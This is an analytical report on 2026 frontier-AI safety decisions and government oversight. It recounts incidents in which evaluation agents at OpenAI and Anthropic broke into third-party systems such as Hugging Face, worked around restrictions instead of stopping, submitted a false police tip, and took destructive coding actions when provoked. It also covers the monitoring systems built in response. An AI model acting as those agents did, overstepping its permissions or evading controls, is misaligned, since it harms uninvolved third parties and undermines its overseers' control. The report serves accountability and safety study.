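A clear rule could have made stopping easier. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line without fear of punishment. At OpenAI, such a rule might have required staff to halt an evaluation whenever agents crossed a network boundary, and to get senior approval before restarting it. It would have caused some unnecessary interruptions, but losing a few days of testing would have done much less harm than a break-in at another company.

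Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that the attack continued for a week before OpenAI realised its own agents were behind it. Hugging Face overcame the attack partly because many of the agents disappeared. The outside investigators thought OpenAI had probably ended the agents' evaluations without knowing what the agents were doing, which would mean it stopped part of the attack by accident.

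The agents had also gained access to a customer's account at Modal Labs, a cloud company, and a user's account at another service. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call the attack the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models independently compromising an uninvolved third party's systems from start to finish.

### How far outsiders could investigate

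After other AI executives demanded more information, OpenAI promised to publish a technical report and said its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI also invited the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour.

Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the company limited them mainly to events between July 7 and 13. This limit excluded most of the period when OpenAI could have prevented the attack, including the decision on June 27. The investigators could explain much better how the agents cooperated than why the staff hadn't stopped them.

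OpenAI had failed to preserve about 10% of the activity logs. It also didn't let the investigators use the model mainly responsible, which it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers. Restricting access to a dangerous model is a sensible precaution, but here it prevented the investigators from testing how the model would have behaved in slightly different circumstances.

They had too much material to analyse without other AI models, which cost about $400,000 at list prices. An OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the incident did most of that work. Greenblatt found that the AI analysis often missed important details or was overconfident. OpenAI plans to rely partly on similar monitoring to prevent another attack.

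A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argues that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could remove material and could refuse access next time. The investigators, in a statement reproduced by beSpacific (2026), say that except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI initially planned for only two days of work, but twice invited them back when the data proved inadequate. Their findings about the agents therefore deserve a fair amount of trust, although OpenAI chose which questions they could answer.

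OpenAI called the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop. In August it dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary. This might bring safety work closer to the people who build the models, but it might also leave nobody clearly responsible for noticing a danger that several groups share.

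### Anthropic finds a false police tip two months late

In July, Anthropic searched its own evaluations and found that its models had broken into real systems. This happened because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the models connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

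All four incidents involved the same partner, so the problem was fairly easy to locate. Kahn reports that Anthropic temporarily paused its high-risk evaluations and some of its training, and tightened its requirements for outside evaluators. It also built a system that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it finds either, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

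In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

Anthropic disclosed this and other incidents on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government websites, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

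The July search had concentrated on cybersecurity tests, where the obvious danger was a break-in. A model can send a false tip through a public form without breaking into anything, so this is easy to miss. It also doesn't take a very capable model, so capability thresholds offer little protection. Until Anthropic identified the source, the police had no practical way to know they should complain to an AI company.

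Anthropic made the disclosure 17 days before it published its prospectus. Admitting to the incidents could have put investors off, but hiding them would have carried legal risks, so the disclosure is only modest evidence of unusual openness.

Suspending internet access was a stronger response than OpenAI's decision in June to let its evaluation continue, but Anthropic's managers had seen what happened at Hugging Face, while OpenAI's on-call staff had no such example. The suspension also has a safety drawback, because agents increasingly work on live websites and a test without them could miss problems that later affect customers. Anthropic would need realistic copies of those websites to avoid moving some of the risk from testing to release.

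### Anthropic holds back a model

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

Anthropic was worried mainly about what people could do with Mythos Preview, since the model's behaviour had improved in some respects. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published tests, describes an experiment in which testers wrote the start of the model's response to provoke destructive actions during coding work. Mythos Preview took such actions 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. The lower rates were still high enough to explain why Anthropic urged its partners to monitor the model.

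The company hasn't published how much revenue it gave up by holding back Mythos. Its accounts imply that total revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to about $11.6 billion in the second, when the restriction began. The restriction didn't stop the company from growing, although it might have grown faster with a general release.

Anthropic may also have given up less than it seemed. It was short of computing capacity that year, so serving a demanding new model to everyone could have left less for existing customers. Talk of a model too dangerous for general release also attracts attention, and security companies have good reason to value early access. These benefits make the decision weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if caution required a very large sacrifice, though the restraint could still have been sincere.

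Limiting who could use the model also did little to make Anthropic's own testing safer. The model's successor, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during one of the evaluations that accidentally had internet access. Anthropic's November pause on releases also leaves the risks of internal testing in place if internal work continues.

OpenAI made an earlier decision of this kind in 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 but at first published only a small version. It feared people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model nine months after the announcement, having found no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so waiting cost it little revenue.

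In 2026, OpenAI also paused limited internal access to a model after it misbehaved during long tasks, according to Agentpedia. The company then tested the model in copies of the settings where it had been working and added more monitoring. Few developers have disclosed such a pause, which can slow research without bringing the publicity of a restricted release.

### Who knew, and who could act

| Case | First to notice a problem | Who made the main decision | Result |
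| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman's dismissal | Senior executives | Four directors | The board reversed it within days |
| Hugging Face | Engineers | On-call staff | The evaluation continued |
| Police tip | Anthropic, after about two months | Anthropic's management | Internal evaluations lost live internet access |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic's testers | Anthropic's management | Only selected organisations got access |

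No mission guardian publicly blocked a release in any of these cases. Management decided to restrict Mythos and suspend internet access, which shows that executives can choose caution, but not that anyone else could force them to. Only OpenAI's 2023 board used its power against a chief executive, and the staff's threat to leave defeated it.

Useful information often took a long time to reach someone who would act on it. Murati put complaints about Altman's management in writing in September 2022, almost 14 months before his dismissal. OpenAI's engineers saw suspicious traffic about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Better reporting might have helped in both cases, but so might a rule for responding to warnings.

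Commercial pressure is easiest to see in the 2023 crisis, where it came from employees and a business partner rather than ordinary shareholders. It is much harder to find in the two cases of agents acting without permission. Weak monitoring and a habit of treating tests as harmless could have caused those failures even without competition.

### The decisions nobody hears about

These cases became public for unusual reasons. Musk sued OpenAI, Hugging Face noticed an intruder, and Anthropic chose to publish what it found. A careless decision that harms nobody may leave no public trace, and the same is true of a manager's decision to delay a release for two weeks to repeat a test. Public cases could therefore make developers look more reckless or more careful than they usually are.

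METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. Even a complete count would need careful interpretation. Anthropic's four break-ins among 481 million transcripts amount to about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts may have involved no real opportunity to break into anything. A count of break-ins would also leave out other kinds of incidents, such as a false police tip.

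Delays are also ambiguous evidence of caution. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed its largest Llama 4 model because of doubts about its performance. An outsider who knew only the dates might have mistaken the delay for caution. Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developers have made many decisions about their models too, but no comparable set of messages, testimony and incident reports exists for those decisions.

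An outside evaluator could learn more about ordinary decisions by choosing 20 at random from a company's records, including decisions about internal uses and minor alerts. For each one, the evaluator could ask what staff knew, whether anyone objected and whether the objection changed the result. Twenty decisions would be far too few to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but enough to detect a common failure. If staff had ignored a serious objection in a fifth of all decisions, a sample of 20 would include at least one such case about 99% of the time.

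## What staff, executives and critics say about the pace

In 2026, many people who build frontier models said publicly that the work was going too fast. Their statements describe ordinary decisions that leave no public record, but the speakers were self-selected, and some had something to gain.

### The July letter

On July 28, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers on the first day, including Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By August 2 it had 1,324, and Willison (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them.

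Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The request is modest enough that someone who thinks a slowdown will probably never be necessary could still sign the letter. OpenAI supported the letter as a company but expected the need to arise only "at some point in the future", according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

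Many people signed, but that doesn't show what most staff think. Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees, so the signers would be only a quarter of its staff even if they all worked there.

### The executives' call to slow down

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a swarm of agents could cooperate against targets nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

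Amodei wants companies to keep training models but to take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying them then would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models show how training can go wrong, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

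He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

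Sam Altman agreed within hours and promised to give evaluators the same access (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). He had been moving in this direction since the July break-ins, when he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Demis Hassabis called the direction right but said the details still needed work, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

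Elon Musk replied only, "Dario is right." It is hard to infer much from this, given his record and business interests. Musk signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause and launched xAI a few months later, as Grech (2026) recalls in *Dario Is Right*. He also rents data centres to Anthropic, and slower progress at the frontier would help xAI catch up.

Jensen Huang disagreed. He runs Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if AI developers slowed down. Three days after Amodei's essay, he told a San Francisco conference that developers should "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

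### Can one company slow down alone?

Executives who favor coordination argue that a company slowing down alone would lose its place at the frontier while its rivals built the same dangerous systems. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will admit evaluators but won't otherwise pace itself unless the whole industry does.

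But this argument combines two claims: as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, each company can slow its own work, but none can slow the others. OpenAI has shown that a company can slow its own work. It stopped training for two weeks after the July incident, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026), which reproduces a Fortune newsletter. In August it also said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. Its revenue still grew strongly that quarter. Anthropic's November pause may last longer, but it applies to general releases, whereas Amodei had asked for slower progress in capabilities.

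A company acting alone can reduce some dangers more than others. If it stops a risky test, its agents can't break out of that test, whatever its rivals do. It can do much less about a rival's AI, although in Gan's economic model a laboratory that slowed down alone still lowered the overall danger somewhat. Companies therefore have good reason to seek an agreement, but the lack of one doesn't excuse them from taking precautions.

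In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, thinks Amodei's conduct reveals his real priorities, because he was very concerned about the risks but not enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. A delay wouldn't have made any model safer by itself, but it would have postponed new shareholders' demands for growth. Karpf's stronger objection is to Amodei's comparison of evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf points out that those supervisors have influence because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

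### Warnings from staff

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026).

Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, though he did not call it fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), so he had no stake in raising Anthropic's valuation. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could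 still have misjudged the risk.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. In a reply that appears in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September that he considers current models low-risk, so his estimate seems to be mostly about future models.

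His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. This was his impression, and no published survey of the companies' staff confirms it.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Its two-week training pause supports the claim about slowing down, but the claim about controls is harder to assess from outside because OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team in August.

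In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen sources, some of whom said the models had been impossible to contain or control even in internal tests. According to Faisal's summary, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (2026), staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, offer narrower products to fewer customers, or stop training stronger models.

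OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and six days later it announced its pause on releases. It also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. That is a serious objection to keeping models internal, since the worst known incidents at both companies happened during internal work. A company that kept its best models to itself would also have a powerful tool that few outsiders could examine.

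### Should a worried employee leave?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an October essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Coxon left the industry and asked other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Hubinger and Marks agree with Coxon about the danger but have stayed.

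Part of the disagreement is about how a resignation would affect the work. A company that loses a pretraining researcher may make slightly slower progress until it finds a replacement, while losing a safety researcher may mean the next model gets weaker tests. So the case for leaving is simpler for someone in Coxon's job than for someone in Hubinger's. But safety staff can make a dangerous project look respectable, and a company may find it easier to release a model when it can point to a large team that checked it.

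Staying at a company is useful only if someone there listens to employees' concerns. Anthropic's management acted on its testers' findings about Mythos Preview, but OpenAI's agents kept running after engineers noticed strange traffic. An employee deciding whether to stay could ask how often a colleague's objection has changed a decision, which staff can judge much better than outsiders.

Amodei's account of hiring suggests that employees have more power than they may realise. In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few candidates have done so, he reports, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, staff who threaten to leave over a bad practice should have a similar effect. Someone who resigns quietly gives up that influence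 for nothing, and a group that sets conditions for staying might achieve more than any one resignation. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that a mass threat to leave can reverse a board's decision, though they used it to bring back a chief executive rather than to change a practice.

### The argument over staying at the frontier

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The statement mainly accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's February decision to drop its promise to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, according to The Next Web's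 *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Such a varied group probably doesn't agree on what a safe company would do.

Amodei had already answered similar criticism in October, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin published nine complaints about Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Calvin's complaints included the company's heavy spending on computing, Claude's role now in leading 26% of its AI development tasks, and its remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine better, including that remark, and called four others ordinary business.

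His main defence was what he calls the "race to the top". The idea is that a careful company shows that responsible practices are compatible with commercial success, and competition for staff and customers then pushes rivals to copy them. He thinks this works much better when the careful company is in the lead, because other companies pay more attention to a leader. As evidence that Anthropic makes sacrifices, he listed its strict filters on biological questions, the delay of Mythos, its refusal to sell to companies based in China and its support for regulation. Mowshowitz agrees that these sacrifices were large, but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make them in several cases.

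Rivals have clearly copied some of Anthropic's safety commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies after Anthropic did, and Altman matched its promise on evaluators the same day. But rivals can just as easily follow Anthropic when it weakens a commitment, and critics accuse both Anthropic and at least one other developer of weakening a promise to pause. Amodei also acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field. To judge the strategy, someone would have to compare the safety practices that spread from Anthropic with how much its competition sped up the field, and nobody has measured either.

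Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project and his colleagues argue that this would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate that agreement. If they are right, a company can't reduce the risks enough by leading the field, even if it behaves as well as Amodei hopes.

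### Is the alarm exaggerated or self-serving?

Ben Goertzel, who has worked for decades on AI with general human-level abilities, rejects the thesis that anyone who builds superintelligence will kill everyone. He also calls Amodei's proposal dubious in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026). The computer scientist Cal Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement (Newport, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). The engineer was wrong about the date, which shows that working at a developer doesn't make someone a good forecaster, although most published forecasts of AI progress since then have underestimated its speed.

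Other critics think the warnings serve the companies. Berkowitz reports that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Anthropic denies that it ever asked for a ban on models with downloadable weights. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. The technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) writes in *Frontier Overhangs* that the call to slow down may be sincere, but that the leading companies would also find the extra time strategically useful.

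A joint slowdown would tend to preserve the leader's position, and a large company can afford testing rules that might ruin a small one, so the legislation Amodei has outlined should face scrutiny. But self-interest doesn't explain some of the evidence well. Coxon gave up his shares, and Hubinger told the public that his employer had no plan for the problem it exists to solve, a message most companies would not choose two months before selling shares.

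Their agreement with Amodei is stronger evidence than his word alone because the three men had different incentives, but it is weaker than three independent opinions because people at these companies talk to one another and may share mistaken assumptions. Insiders have seen unreleased models resist control, so their reports about that deserve a lot of weight. They have no special data on human extinction, so a figure such as 10% is closer to an informed guess.

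### What staff are free to say

These warnings contain few details that outsiders could check, perhaps partly because of confidentiality terms. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. A few weeks earlier, Vox had revealed that departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Anthropic has promised not to use such agreements to silence safety concerns, but staff at any developer can still have a duty to protect trade secrets, which may include a model's test results.

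Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, but an AI company can take an enormous risk without breaking any law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly addresses this. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and their employer may not retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

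The law protects fewer people than its purpose suggests. A pretraining researcher like Coxon might not count as someone who manages safety risks, and a social media post isn't a report to the authorities. An employee who follows the protected route can give officials the details Coxon's post lacked, but the public may never learn of the report.

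## The record of government oversight

A government can make a developer disclose information, test its models, delay or block a release, or punish it after something goes wrong. Most AI laws in force in late 2026 rely on disclosure. But the US federal government got two models taken off the market in June 2026 and delayed a third, even though Congress had written no law for that purpose.

| Rule | Start | Companies must disclose | Government can test | Government can block | Maximum fine |
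| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes | No | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Yes | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable a year later | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's generative AI rules | August 2023 | Mainly to regulators | Yes | Yes, for public services | Varies |
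| US framework for frontier models | August 2026 | Not published | If the company agrees | Officially no | None known |

### State laws built on disclosure

California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety policy, follow it, and report on the risks of each new frontier model when they release it. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally.

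Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own safety policy had mostly broken a promise. It can now be fined up to $1 million per violation, though only California's attorney general can sue for the money. The law leaves most of the policy's content to the company, which can weaken the policy as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fine is also small for a company like Anthropic, which took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

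Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody could fall outside the definition, and Claude's false police tip almost certainly would.

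The clearest public dispute under SB 53 began in February 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model's cyber abilities as "High", and its safety policy seemed to require extra safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement was meant to cover only models that could also work alone for long periods. No penalty is publicly known. The dispute shows that a vague policy can protect a company, because SB 53 holds companies to the policies they write themselves.

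New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, so it has no enforcement record. It follows SB 53 closely but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before the law was final.

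President Trump has tried to discourage state laws like these. In a December 2025 executive order, he told White House advisers to work with Congress on a national framework that would override such laws, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

### The EU can test and withdraw models

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe to document them, summarise their training data and have a copyright policy. Companies must also test the most powerful models, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

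The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, though models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, examine a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion. The actual limit would be lower because the law uses the previous year's revenue and the company has been growing fast.

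A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The signatories promise, for example, to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Because the deadline runs from that discovery, a company that took a week to recognise its own agents, as OpenAI did in July, would still have five days to report the breach.

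No fine or withdrawal order against a frontier developer has become public in the four months since the Commission gained these powers. That is too short a time to conclude that it won't use them. A more lasting limitation is that the duties apply only to models that companies put on the European market. It is doubtful at best that they cover a prototype that never leaves the company, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. California's law is weaker in most ways but requires some reporting on internal use.

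### China reviews public services before launch

Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must submit a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. In practice, the company waits for approval from the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Of these governments, only China's has a routine, openly acknowledged power to hold back a product before launch.

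The review mostly concerns content. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies were to put at least 1,000 sample questions to a model and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The standard's list of 31 risks includes political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could pass despite having dangerous abilities that the questions didn't test. The rules also exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public.

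China may soon regulate earlier stages of AI development. On November 3, 2026, its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. The same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Neither statement binds Alibaba or DeepSeek yet, but both weaken the argument that China would never accept limits on frontier AI.

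The regulator publishes lists of the services it has approved, but not of those it has refused or sent back for changes. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the review stops anything.

### Washington's voluntary reviews

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models that developers submit voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI have submitted models since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. These tests can be useful even though CAISI can't block a model. In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could have combined to take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

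On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order for a new voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called it an important step. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Heath (2026) still objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order rested on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking, in which agencies publish a draft and answer comments.

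The White House has not published the framework, which it says it finished on August 1. A month later, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal offices to find out what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority supports it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release these details in early November. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, adds that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

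Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed list of cyber tests could help an attacker or let a developer train a model to pass them. A list of participating companies or an explanation of the government's legal authority seems much less useful to an attacker.

### How the government forced out Fable and Mythos

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to deny all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (the version of Mythos open to the public). The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

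The government was worried about a possible jailbreak that would let people use Fable to find software vulnerabilities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported that Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says a jailbreak report from Amazon apparently prompted the decision, and calls the action arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. Amazon sells AI models too, but a purely commercial motive for its report is less likely because it is also one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and suppliers and had a lot to lose from a shutdown.

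Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its cyber safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk. Customers began regaining access to the models the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove (2026)), a description that gives other developers little idea of the standard they would have to meet.

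The legal basis was weak. Export law lets Commerce confidentially notify a single company that it needs a licence to export something, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies several problems with how Commerce used this power. Commerce's letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It also treated access by a foreigner in the United States as an export, which is correct only if Anthropic is "releasing" its technology to the user.

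A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release. Its best argument that the rules still apply is probably that users can distill the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with enough effort, and the rules don't count sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

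The company Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on June 23. Commerce withdrew the restrictions a week later, so a court is less likely to decide whether they were lawful. Without a ruling, a future administration could try the same restrictions again.

### Is this a licensing system?

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it first released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On July 8, 12 days after the limited release began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

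Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by his employer, the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that the result is licensing in practice, although no single step created a licence. In his account, OpenAI received its request two weeks after the government had shown with Anthropic what it could do to a company. The government then decided when the wider release could happen. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion.

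Under a licensing system, a company can't lawfully release a product without permission. Conner's argument therefore depends on what would happen if a developer refused a request and released its model anyway, which no developer is known to have tried. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate, such as avoiding blame for a cyberattack. Still, one export ban is enough to make a company with billions of dollars at stake take the next request seriously.

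Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he worries mainly that a president with secret rules could favour friends. Officials could, for example, give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the military's use of its models. Without published evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether officials were responding to a dangerous jailbreak or to a company they disliked.

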